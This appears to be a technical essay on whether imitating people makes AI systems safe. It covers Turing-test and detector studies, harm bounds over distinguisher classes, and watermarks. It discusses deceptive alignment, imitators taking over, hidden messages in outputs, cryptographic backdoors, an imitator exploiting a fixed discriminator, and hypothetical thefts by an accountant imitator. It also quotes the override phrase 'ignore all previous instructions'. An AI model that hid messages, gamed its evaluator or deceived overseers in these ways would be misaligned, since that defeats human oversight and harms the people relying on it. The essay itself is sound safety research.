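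Retrodiction doesn't depend on detecting such differences. If an imitator put hidden messages in 99% of its pictures, it would have only 1% of its probability for pictures like the person's, and its loss would rise by about 4.6 nats per picture. Hiding a message in 1% of its pictures would add only 0.01, so Taylor's conclusion that retrodiction has no problem with hidden messages is true only of frequent ones. Similarly, an action that the person never takes and the imitator takes once in a thousand outputs adds only 0.001.

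Log loss penalizes an imitator much more for leaving out things the person does than for adding things the person doesn't do. If the person gives some reply 1% of the time and the imitator never does, the loss is infinite. An imitator that only repeats a stored list of images can pass every discriminator of limited size, but it gives almost all new images zero probability, so its log loss becomes infinite almost as soon as it is tested on new images. Training by log loss therefore protects well against a lack of variety but less well against rare additions, which matter more when a single action can do harm.

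Taylor sees two drawbacks. First, a program may imitate a person efficiently even though no efficient model gives that person's answers a high probability. The factoring exercises show this for next-word prediction, but other forms of retrodiction can handle them. A model could choose the primes before writing anything, and a scorer could read the primes from the teacher's finished sentence and work out how likely the model was to choose them.

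Pseudorandom text is harder to predict. Suppose a person runs a good generator on a random 50-bit seed and writes down the 200 output bits. A program that does the same imitates her perfectly and gives each of her outputs a probability of about 2^−50, for a loss of 35 nats. A fast model can't give most of her outputs a probability above 2^−190. Fewer than one in 1,024 of all 200-bit strings can have a probability that high, so the model's probabilities would provide a fast test for distinguishing her outputs from coin tosses, which a good generator rules out. The model's loss therefore stays near 139 nats, the loss of a model that tosses coins. The coin-tossing model has a much higher loss than the perfect imitator, but no fast test can distinguish its outputs from hers.

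The second drawback of log loss is that it doesn't show how good an imitator is in absolute terms. Cao and Vempala prove that if a model's loss per token is within δ of the lowest possible, then no test on k tokens, however much computation it uses, has an advantage above √(kδ/2). For k = 100, a δ of 0.0002 would keep every advantage at or below 0.1. But nobody knows the lowest possible loss for human text, because it depends on how unpredictable people are. A loss of 2 per token could mean that the model is nearly perfect, or that it hasn't learned a rule that would make much of the text predictable. A developer can still check the finished model's Sudoku solutions or multiply the factors it gives, which can reveal failures that the loss doesn't.

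## What do stronger tests find in today's imitations of people?

Researchers also test finished models directly, because a model's loss doesn't show how close it is to the people it imitates. In several studies since 2025, language models fooled many human judges in short conversations, but software could still distinguish most of the models' text from text written by people.

### Human judges

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's game with 284 people. In each of 1,023 games, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The median game had only eight messages. A short prompt told some models to convince the judge they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

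| AI system | Persona in prompt | Share of games in which judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA (a rule-based program from the 1960s) | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's share, so the imitator here is the model together with its prompt.

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if judges don't pick the person significantly more than half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona passes easily by this standard, but it can still be distinguished from a person. Judges would mistake a perfect imitator for the person half the time, but they mistook GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time, so reversing their verdicts would correctly identify the person in 73% of games.

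LLaMA without the persona won nearly half of its games (33 of 70) against judges from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be as high as about 65%. The result is also weak evidence about other judges. Against undergraduates, the same model won only 14 of 53 games, perhaps because students could ask each other about things they had in common.

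Most judges made small talk. The most accurate ones typed something strange or tried phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did this, and they may have been better judges to begin with.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticizes such short games and argues for longer ones that include voice and video. Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 people and 396 games, and the median conversation had 22 messages. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that judges took GPT-5 for the person in 59% of its games, LLaMA in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The two language models again had a persona.

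Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system's English responses to be human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers.

Results for group conversations vary. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) picked the real discussion over a generated one 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where people and AI systems chatted in groups, human judges were right 72% of the time. If the reported precision of 50% and recall of 66% cover the same judgments, a judge who gave everyone the more common label would also have been right 72% of the time. On the same assumption, the judges' advantage, which doesn't depend on how many participants are human, is about 0.40. The AI systems' messages were more than three times as long as people's, which is an easy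 difference to test for.

### Software on the same conversations

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick out the conversation between two people in each of 557 pairs from the five-minute games. The software could read the transcripts but, unlike the original judges, could not ask questions.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without persona | AI with persona |
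|---|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPTZero | 89% | Little difference | Little difference |

GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the output of popular language models, did much worse on ELIZA. It was correct 59% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognized ELIZA every time. These judges therefore can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. On the persona conversations, reversing the human verdicts would have made them 60% correct, about as accurate as either language model, but a tester would have to know in advance to reverse them.

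Hager and colleagues also trained two small classifiers on the conversations. One used only word frequencies in the messages from the person or AI being judged, and got 47% right. With 557 pairs, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so this method probably can't do much better than chance here. But DistilBERT, a small neural network that takes word order into account, got 78% right on the whole conversations. Part of its success may come from the human judge's own messages, which the word-frequency classifier didn't use.

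The best judges are newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on those models' outputs, so they might do worse at judging a current model.

### Missing a difference that is there

When a judge can't tell an imitator from a person, either their outputs don't differ or the judge misses the difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could identify the source from its mistakes. They then showed each of 3,824 people a pair of answers, one human and one AI, and asked them to pick out either the AI's answer or the person's.

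The percentages below are approximate conversions of the paper's sensitivity scores. The last row gives the result for a simple statistical model that uses 12 features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors.

| Judge | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People asked to find the AI's answer | 78% | 66% |
| People asked to find the person's answer | 73% | 56% |
| GPT-5, either task | Not tested | 91–92% |
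| Model with 12 features | 98% | 93% |

The human judges therefore missed a difference that was in the text. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's. GPT-5's were much closer in length but had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. The judges still gave weight to length, which was no longer useful. Judges who often used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, mainly because they relied on punctuation and typing errors.

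GPT-4 also judged answers from its own generation of models, and tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the person. It was right about two thirds of the time when asked to find the AI, but only about a quarter of the time when asked to find the person. Length did help distinguish the two sources, but GPT-4 wrongly treated longer answers as the person's in the second task.

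### Classifiers trained on social media replies

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight language models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. The researchers then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to tell these replies from human ones, and measured its accuracy on replies it had not trained on.

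When the models had only a description of the user, BERT correctly classified replies as human or machine at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. Since half the replies were human, that is an advantage of at least 0.7 on a single reply. On X, the models' use of hashtags and emojis helped distinguish their replies from human ones. Scores from a program that rates toxic language helped on all three platforms.

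Pagan and colleagues tried several ways to bring the models closer to the users:

| Change | Effect on BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding a description of the user | Little or none |
| Adding ten of the user's earlier replies | Down about 2–6 points |
| Adding relevant earlier posts by the user | Down about 2–10 points |
| Further training on the platform's replies | Mixed, sometimes up |
| Generating 20 replies and keeping the one that another classifier rated most human | Usually down a further 5–10 points |

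No model reached 50%. After the changes to the prompts and training, hashtags and emojis mattered less, and average word length became the most informative feature.

Models trained only to predict the next word were generally harder to detect than versions tuned to follow instructions. This fits the theory of log loss, whose guarantee no longer applies once developers train a model for another objective. The one model with 70 billion parameters was no more humanlike than much smaller ones.

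Making the replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers instead kept whichever of 20 replies was closest to the real one, the median rose to 0.36, but these replies were not consistently harder to detect. The similarity scores are difficult to interpret because a person might answer the same post differently on another day, so even a perfect imitator could score below 1.

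All these accuracies are for single replies. If a classifier is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 15 replies from one account is right about 98% of the time. Errors on the same account are probably not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Surveys

Researchers also use language models as "digital twins", which receive information about a particular person and answer survey questions as that person would. Twins' answers can have the same average as people's and still be easy to tell apart from them. Suppose that on a five-point scale, 10% of people answer 1, 20% answer 2, 40% answer 3, 20% answer 4 and 10% answer 5. If 10% of twins answer 2, 80% answer 3 and 10% answer 4, both averages are 3. But a test that outputs 1 only when the answer is 3 does so for 80% of twins and 40% of people, so its advantage is 0.4.

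*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found this pattern in a preregistered study of how people rate their own quantitative and intuitive skills. On one scale, the average was 3.579 for people and 3.573 for their twins, but the twins' answers consistently varied less from one respondent to another. The twins' answers to related questions also agreed with each other at least as closely as people's did. A test that looks at several answers from the same respondent could use any excess agreement to tell twins from people, even if each answer looked normal on its own.

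The paper suggests that the twins may drift toward the language model's own average answer. A simpler possible cause is that each twin gives its best guess for its person. Best guesses vary less than people's actual answers, even when every guess is as good as the information allows, because they leave out whatever the information can't predict. Drawing each answer at random from the model's probabilities would restore that variation, if the probabilities were accurate.

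Averages don't always match either. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), which used questions about trust in the health care system, twins again clustered around the middle. On two questions, they also expressed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust than people did. If both sets of answers followed bell curves of equal width, that gap would give a test that uses one answer an advantage of about 0.5.

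### Discriminators as a reward

Some developers now train language models against a discriminator, as in a GAN. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ye, Dong and colleagues trained a model this way to imitate another AI system, GPT-5-Chat, from its text alone. The discriminator starts as a copy of the imitator with an added output that produces a score. It learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the imitator's, and reinforcement learning rewards the imitator for high scores.

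An imitator with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before this training and 52.1 after it, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Ordinary training on GPT-5-Chat's answers raised its score only to 50.6. GPT-4o assigned these scores for answer quality, so they don't show that a new discriminator would fail to tell the imitator from GPT-5-Chat.

When the discriminator stayed fixed, the imitator learned to exploit it. After about 300 training steps, the imitator was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than GPT-5-Chat's, because the discriminator scored them highly. When the discriminator kept learning from the imitator's latest answers, Ye and colleagues saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps. They also chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so the discriminator was not their only safeguard.

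In a small artificial example, adversarial training concentrated probability on some of the demonstrator's common outputs, while ordinary training spread it over all of them. Ye and colleagues regard this concentration as an advantage when the imitator can't reproduce everything. But it also makes the outputs less varied, which tests on many outputs can detect.

A discriminator can lose its ability to detect earlier imitations even as it keeps training. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains a model on expert demonstrations, describes an imitator that cycled through patterns, each of which fooled the discriminator for a while. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends on which of the imitator's answers the discriminator has trained against, and keeps old comparisons in the training data to stabilize the reward. *Learning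 Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reuses old outputs, and it limits the size of the reward. It updates the discriminator several times for each change to the imitator, because an undertrained discriminator gives a noisy reward that is easier to exploit.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator trained on human answers with a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The discriminator's score counts only if the answer passes the check, so the imitator gains nothing from wrong answers that look human. Training updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest answers falls below a set level, which keeps it from becoming too strong for the imitator to learn from. This makes training more stable, but it also makes fooling the discriminator weak evidence that the answers are like a person's. A tester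 could learn more by taking the finished model's answers and training a new discriminator on them without that limit.

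## Which tests must a guarantee include for the imitator's actions to be safe?

The tests in these studies detect many harmless differences, such as longer answers or denser punctuation, so an imitator that fails all of them could still be safe. Passing all of them also doesn't rule out harmful actions, such as stealing from an employer.

### The case for safety by imitation

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano defines "in its place" by imagining the user operating the system by remote control. If the job is too hard for a person alone, the copycat can imitate a person who already has help from another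 AI system. Christiano still thinks the idea is seriously flawed, because a machine often can't match a person exactly.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply the same reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be "easily distinguishable" from any human. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it is unlikely to act this way. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like.

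The "easily distinguishable" step of the argument relies on a distinguisher. Anyone could tell the imitator from a person after a takeover, but a test that helps prevent the takeover has to do so earlier, when its only input is the purchase order or the few hundred lines of code with which the plan begins.

History is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has ever had the means to take control of humanity, and so the record doesn't show what people would do with them. An imitator that runs as a million copies, or a thousand times faster than its demonstrator, may have options that the demonstrator never had. A faithful imitator might never acquire such means, since few people try to gather so much power, but this is a guess about people that tests on their recorded behavior can't confirm.

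Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper answering six arguments that an advanced imitator would become dangerous anyway, usually because some part of it pursues goals of its own. One argument, known as deceptive alignment, is that this part imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then acts on its own goals later. Such an imitator would pass any test of its behavior in training. Cohen and Hutter reply that a part which exists only because it improves predictions does not need to model a world that continues after the next adjustment of the network's parameters. They add that if the part's only job in training is to approve the imitation, a constant "yes" would work as well, and training should put the part's parameters to better use. They admit that this second reply is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

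Cohen and Hutter also consider an imitator that is continuing a story about an AI system taking over the world and might carry out the takeover. They argue that a human author doesn't know a plan that would work, so a good imitation of the author wouldn't contain one. If they are right, the remaining danger is that the imitation isn't good enough, and the F-distance can measure part of that shortfall.

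### When the harm test belongs to F

Let x be a situation, a an action, and h(x, a) the harm test, which gives the probability that the action leads to a specified harm. Suppose the imitator and the demonstrator face situations from the same distribution. Write E_I and E_D for averages over those situations and over the actions that the imitator or the demonstrator takes in them. The overall probability of harm is the average of h, so if h is in F and the F-distance is at most ε,

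Pr[harm by imitator] − Pr[harm by demonstrator] = E_I[h(x, a)] − E_D[h(x, a)] ≤ d_F ≤ ε

The first inequality holds because the harm test h is in F. The proof uses nothing else about F, so a class that contains only h is enough.

The tests so far output 0 or 1, while h is a probability. A test can account for this by outputting 1 with probability h(x, a). Alternatively, F can contain a test for whether h is above t, for every threshold t from 0 to 1. The difference between how often these tests output 1 for the imitator and for the demonstrator, averaged over all thresholds, equals the difference in harm. A single threshold isn't enough. If each of the demonstrator's actions carries a 1% risk and each of the imitator's carries a 49% risk, a test for risks above 50% always outputs 0, although the imitator does 49 times as much harm.

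The same argument works for performance. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) addresses imitation when the demonstrator's reward is unknown. If the imitator matches the demonstrator's average on every function in a class that includes the true reward, it must earn the same reward on average, however much it differs in other ways. This is called moment matching, because such averages are called moments in statistics.

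An exact harm test is rarely available, because harm depends on how the world responds. Whether a payment is theft depends on who controls the account and what the client agreed to. A developer can use a more cautious test instead. If a test T in F never gives a lower value than h, then

Pr[harm by imitator] ≤ E_I[T] ≤ E_D[T] + ε

For example, T could output 1 on any payment to an account that the client hasn't approved. This test takes a few lines of code and catches every theft, provided no approved account belongs to the thief. But if 2% of the accountant's own payments are legitimate ones to unapproved accounts, the bound allows her imitator to steal in up to 2% + ε of payments. A cautious test therefore works well only if the demonstrator almost never triggers it.

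A developer might also train a network to estimate h. Its errors then add to the bound, both where it overestimates the harm in the demonstrator's actions and where it underestimates the harm in the imitator's. Records of past human actions help to check for the overestimates but are of little use for the underestimates, because the imitator's most dangerous actions may be ones that no person has taken.

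A developer who already has a good harm test can use it more simply, by blocking every action it flags. A guarantee for a large class F is more valuable for harms that nobody has listed. If F contains every network up to some size, it contains the harm test for each harm that a network of that size can recognize.

### What an additive bound allows

The allowance ε does not depend on how careful the demonstrator is. With ε = 0.001 and a million independent actions, the imitator may cause up to 1,000 extra harms on average, even if the demonstrator never causes any. Keeping the chance of any extra harm in those million actions below 1% requires an ε of about 10^−8.

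To be 95% confident that the imitator's rate of harm is below r, we need about 3/r independent trials in which it causes no harm. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials would be about e^(−rn), which is 5% when n is 3/r. Showing that the rate is below 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without harm, and showing it is below 10^−8 takes about 300 million.

These figures are for one harm test that the developer chose in advance. Estimating the F-distance for all networks with a million parameters takes far more data. Ignoring constants, the earlier estimate of p/ε² means that an ε of 0.001 requires about 10^12 outputs from the imitator and as many from the demonstrator, which is more payments than any accountant makes.

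A different kind of guarantee compares the imitator's probability of each event with the demonstrator's. One way to do this is to limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator, which is the average, over the imitator's outputs, of log(imitator's probability / demonstrator's probability). The divergence is infinite if the imitator ever does something that the demonstrator never does. If the demonstrator causes a harm with probability 10^−9 and the divergence is at most 0.01, the imitator causes that harm with probability at most about 0.0008. An additive bound of 0.01 would allow a probability more than ten times as high.

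Unfortunately, training by log loss limits the divergence in the opposite direction, which hardly penalizes an imitator for occasionally doing things the person never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how this can undermine a common safety measure, in which developers train a language model by reinforcement learning and penalize it for diverging from the original imitator. Suppose a person never takes some action, and the imitator takes it with probability 0.001. An agent that always takes it diverges from the imitator by only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

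Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem persists for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable model of the person by its simplicity and its fit to the data. In a situation unlike any in its data, the imitator can't rule out simple behavior that the person would never show. An agent can then get nearly maximal reward for a modest penalty, which grows extremely slowly with more training data. They also found signs of this weakness when they fine-tuned a language model against a penalty based on Mixtral-8x7B, although the resulting behavior was bad but not catastrophic.

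Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse, even if the imitation were perfect. With a limit of 0.001, an agent could behave exactly like the person 99.9% of the time and follow whatever plan earns the most reward the other 0.1%, however destructive that plan is.

### How errors build up over a sequence

Many harms take several actions, and the hybrid argument from Yao's theorem shows how the bound changes for them. The argument starts with a run of T actions by the demonstrator and replaces them with the imitator's actions one at a time, beginning with the last. Each replacement therefore happens in a situation that the demonstrator's actions led to.

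Suppose F contains, for every position in the run, the test that gives the probability of harm if a given action is taken there and the imitator then continues alone. Then replacing the human's action with the imitator's at one position adds at most ε to the probability of harm, so replacing all T actions in the run adds at most Tε. With ε = 0.001, that is 10 percentage points for a run of 100 actions. For 1,000 actions it is 100 percentage points, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

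This test is demanding because it requires predicting what the imitator will do after its own mistakes. A driver who always stays in her lane provides no examples of steering back from the shoulder. Suppose her imitator leaves the lane with probability 0.0001 per second and never returns. On a drive of 1,000 seconds, it spends about 50 seconds off the road on average. If it recovered within a second each time, it would spend only about 0.1 seconds there.

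Swamy and colleagues compare three ways to choose the tests. They allow a loss of up to 1 at each of T steps, so a single early mistake can cause a total loss of up to T. H is the largest total loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

| What the tests measure | Where the situations come from | What the developer needs | Extra cost over T steps, up to a constant factor |
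|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of each step as it happens | The imitator's own runs | A simulator or the real environment | εT |
| Future cost if the imitator continues | Records of the demonstrator | Only the records | εT² |
| Future cost if the demonstrator continues | The imitator's own runs | The environment, and a demonstrator who says what she would do | εHT |

For T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and H = 5, the three bounds are 1, 1,000 and 5. With only the records, the imitator could incur the maximum loss at nearly every step. Asking the demonstrator helps when she could quickly correct a mistake, as on a straight road. If the car has gone over a cliff, her advice comes too late, and H is about as large as T.

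Measuring harm as it happens gives the best bound and needs the simplest tests, which only have to recognize harm, not predict it. But someone has to let the harm happen or simulate it accurately. Training is also harder, because the imitator has to choose whole sequences of actions. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences, while a method that considers each step separately has only 200 options to compare.

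Log loss can avoid this growth with T when the imitator learns from complete runs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) compares the imitator with the demonstrator using the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up (√P − √Q)² over all possible runs, where P and Q are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the imitator produce a given run. If the developer uses n independent demonstrations to pick the model with the lowest log loss from a finite list of N models that includes the demonstrator, this distance is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

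This gives a simple bound on harm. If the demonstrator never causes a certain harm, then P is 0 for every run in which it happens, and those runs together add exactly the imitator's probability of harm, q, to the distance. Therefore

q ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

The bound covers any harm over the whole run, whether or not a fast test could recognize it, and it doesn't depend on the number of steps. But it requires a lot of data. If specifying a model on the list takes a million bits, N is 2^1,000,000, and getting q below 0.001 takes about 1.4 billion complete demonstrations. The list must also contain an exact model of the demonstrator. For the forged hotel bills, it would have to include a model with the clerk's 10^12-gate rule, and training would have to find that model.

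An imitator cannot exactly match continuous actions, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own. For example, a one-millimeter error that grows by 10% per step reaches about 14 meters after 100 steps.

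The proof uses two possible systems that an imitator can't distinguish using the demonstrations. In each one, the demonstrator's corrections keep the system stable, but the same corrections would destabilize the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing led to larger errors at first but ended up better than every learned imitator.

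The theorem applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, as long as the imitator responds smoothly to the current situation and any randomness in its actions is the same in every situation. Simchowitz and colleagues found that imitators did better when they committed to several actions at a time. They also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent the exponential growth. In some systems where disturbances don't die out on their own, no method can avoid this growth by learning from demonstrations alone.

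### Rare situations and chosen ones

Like the guarantee for next-word prediction, the F-distance averages over situations. If one kind of situation makes up a share w of the data, the extra harm within it can be as high as ε/w. With ε = 0.001, the extra harm can reach 10% in a situation that comes up once in 100 cases, and it has no limit in one that comes up once in 1,000 cases or less often.

Suppose one in 5,000 messages to the accountant is an urgent request to move money, apparently from the client's chief executive. She always phones to check. Her imitator could pay every such request without checking and raise the overall rate of harm by at most 0.0002. But if someone sends these requests deliberately, they may no longer be rare, and the rate of harm could rise well above that figure.

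The developer can collect more examples of the rare case, but has to know which situations to collect. Suppose half the test situations are urgent requests, and F includes a test that applies the harm test to urgent requests and outputs 0 on everything else. Then an ε of 0.001 limits the extra harm in urgent requests to 0.002.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

An additive bound of 0.01 allows the probability of a harm to rise from 1% to 2%, or from one in a billion to 1%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider the second change much more serious, because people may have very good reasons to keep an event's probability that low. Their imitator has a separate guarantee for each event and doesn't use distinguishers.

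The imitator keeps several models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it predicted her past actions. Suppose the demonstrator is an accountant, and three models of her are still plausible. They give her a 90%, 80% and 70% chance of paying an invoice, and a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of holding it back. The imitator uses the lowest figure for each action, so it has a 70% chance of paying the invoice and a 10% chance of holding it back. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks her to decide.

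If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the person it imitates would. An action that she never takes has probability 0 in the correct model, so the lowest probability among the plausible models is also 0.

Given a number α, a model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the correct model had weight w before any data came in, it stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

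Now take any event that would happen with probability p within t steps if the demonstrator took every action. The probability that it happens with the imitator in charge, while the correct model stays plausible, is at most about

t²s / (log(t²s / 27p))³, where s = k(24/w + 12)/α³

Here k is the number of possible actions, and the formula leaves out a small correction. The bound goes to 0 as p does. To derive it, let θ be the chance that the imitator asks at a given step. Counting her answers, the probability of each action is at most 1 + θ times the probability that she would give it. These factors multiply over a run, but a separate theorem shows that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most s, so the imitator asks less and less often.

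The theorem needs no distinguisher class because it limits the probability of every action directly. That covers all the events those actions can lead to, including harms that nobody could recognize in time. The difficulty is instead in the models, one of which must be exactly right and feasible for the imitator to run. The developer must also set α well below w without knowing w. The demonstrator must remain available to answer, and an action must have the same effect whether she or the imitator chose it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends this imitator as a safer starting point for reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that it is intractable without approximations that nobody has yet been able to evaluate.

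The bound is also hard to make small. With two possible actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, s is about 5 × 10^11, so the bound falls below 1% only if p is less than 10^−1,600,000. In practice, the formula helps only with things the demonstrator would never do, and even for those, there is up to a 1% chance that the correct model drops out. Setting α to 10^−7 reduces this chance to at most one in a million but makes s a trillion times larger, so the limit on how often the imitator asks becomes useless.

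It did much better in a small simulation of a travel agency. An agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants a particular mix of four features, such as a Michelin star, and quits if there is strong evidence that the mix is wrong. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the agent. In 20 runs of about 12,300 requests each, it asked the agent for help an average of 487 times (about 4% of requests), and no client ever quit. The simulation ensured that one of the models was correct, which is the assumption that would be hardest to meet with a real person.

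### The tests needed for one harm

Suppose the accountant never moves a client's money into an account she controls, and her firm wants at most a 1% chance that her imitator does so in a million payments. If the firm relies on tests, the advantage of a test for theft on a single payment has to be below 10^−8. F also has to contain several kinds of test:

- A test that reads the invoice, the client's instructions and the payment together. The amount and the account number can each look normal when the money is going to the wrong place.
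- A test that uses reliable information about who controls each account, or a cautious replacement such as a test for accounts the client hasn't approved. The replacement is useful only if the accountant herself almost never pays such accounts.
- The same test restricted to urgent requests, new clients and every other unusual case where a theft might happen, with enough examples of each in the data.
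- A test that adds up many payments. An imitator could round each one down by a cent and collect the difference in a single account, and no payment would look like theft on its own.
- A test of payments that follow from the imitator's own earlier actions. If it has added a false supplier to the list of approved accounts, a later payment to that supplier will pass any test that trusts the list.

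## What must the tester be able to compute and see?

The firm's list of tests covers one kind of theft, and nobody could write such a list for every harm. Chen and colleagues suggest a reason this may not matter. They argue that if no polynomial-time program can tell an imitator's outputs from the real thing, the outputs should be good enough for people and for any later use, which presumably also takes only polynomial time. On this view, the total variation and Wasserstein distances are stricter than necessary, and a better measure of closeness would account for computing power.

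### When the user is no stronger than the tests

The argument treats the user as part of the test and applies the harm-test bound. If a fast program can simulate what someone does with an output and check whether the result is harmful, that program is a test in F, so the bound covers the harm.

A lock that opens for an imitator's output but almost never for the real thing is itself a distinguisher. Suppose an imitator of coin tosses produces 200-bit strings from a 50-bit seed, and a lock on a tank of poison opens only for strings the imitator can produce. Real coin tosses open the lock with probability at most 2^−150, while the imitator's strings open it every time, so the lock distinguishes the two with an advantage of nearly 1. If the lock is fast enough to belong to F, the imitator doesn't pass the tests in F.

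Chen and colleagues put a figure on how little any lock in F can do. For an m-bit seed and d-bit strings, its chance of being right on an equal mixture of coin tosses and the generator's strings is at most

1/2 + ε/2 + 2^(m−d−1)

With ε = 0.001, this is 50.05%. A lock that works has to search the seeds or store all the generator's strings, which takes more computing power or storage than the tests in F have.

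Harm of this kind therefore requires someone outside the class, who may just be a person with a later computer. At a billion seeds per second per machine, a million machines would take about 38 years to try every 80-bit seed. If machines doubled in speed every two years, a million machines bought 20 years from now would take two weeks, and the imitator's outputs might still be stored then.

Other people are outside the class of testers because they see more of the imitator's outputs. A developer might test an imitator's auction bids one at a time, while a rival who sees thousands of them could learn to predict the next one. Harm can also come from what many users do together. The relevant test then has to cover all the outputs those users received, and the hybrid argument gives a bound of ε times the number of outputs.

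### People who hold a secret

Like the supplier who knew the seed of the auditor's imitator, someone with a secret can have an advantage over the testers without any extra computing power. Watermarks, which are signals that a developer adds to a language model's text in order to recognize it later, show how large this advantage can be. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, prove that if one-way functions exist, a developer can add a watermark to any language model with the following properties:

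- Without a secret key, no fast program can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it chooses each prompt after reading the answers to earlier ones.
- With the key, a fast program can recognize the model's response, or a long enough piece of it, provided the response involved enough random choices.
- Text that someone wrote independently of the key has a negligible chance of setting off the detector.

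The first two properties can both hold only if the key is secret. If everyone could run the detector, it would be a fast test for telling the two models apart.

The bounded-user argument holds for people without the key. Christ and colleagues use it to conclude that no user can notice any loss of quality. They add that a developer could even publish the key, because the text would remain just as good for every purpose that doesn't involve the key.

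A watermark does no harm, but a hidden message might. In Taylor's example on Arbital, the imitator hides messages in photos of cat drawings. Christ and colleagues note that applying the usual definition of a secure hidden message to watermarks gives their definition of undetectability. The harm from a hidden message again depends on someone outside the class. If the accountant's imitator hid a client's bank details in a picture, nobody would lose money until the picture reached someone who could read the message.

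Christ and colleagues also cite work from 2022 that used cryptography to place undetectable backdoors in neural networks. A backdoor lets a person who knows a secret change what the network does. People designed these watermarks and backdoors deliberately, so the results aren't evidence that ordinary training produces hidden signals. They matter most when a developer doesn't trust everyone who helped make the imitator.

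Hiding a signal also requires some randomness in the original model's responses. If the model always gives the same response to a prompt, any change to that response is detectable. Christ and colleagues measure this randomness for a given response by its empirical entropy, −log₂ of the probability that the model gives that response.

A watermark can be detected reliably only in responses that the model was unlikely to produce. Suppose that, for any fixed text, at most a fraction δ of the possible keys would make the detector flag it. Then the chance that the model produces a particular response and the detector flags it is also at most δ. If the model produces that response with probability p, the detector flags it at most a fraction δ/p of the times it appears. With δ equal to one in a billion, reliable detection requires a response with a probability of about one in a billion or less, which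 means at least about 30 bits of entropy.

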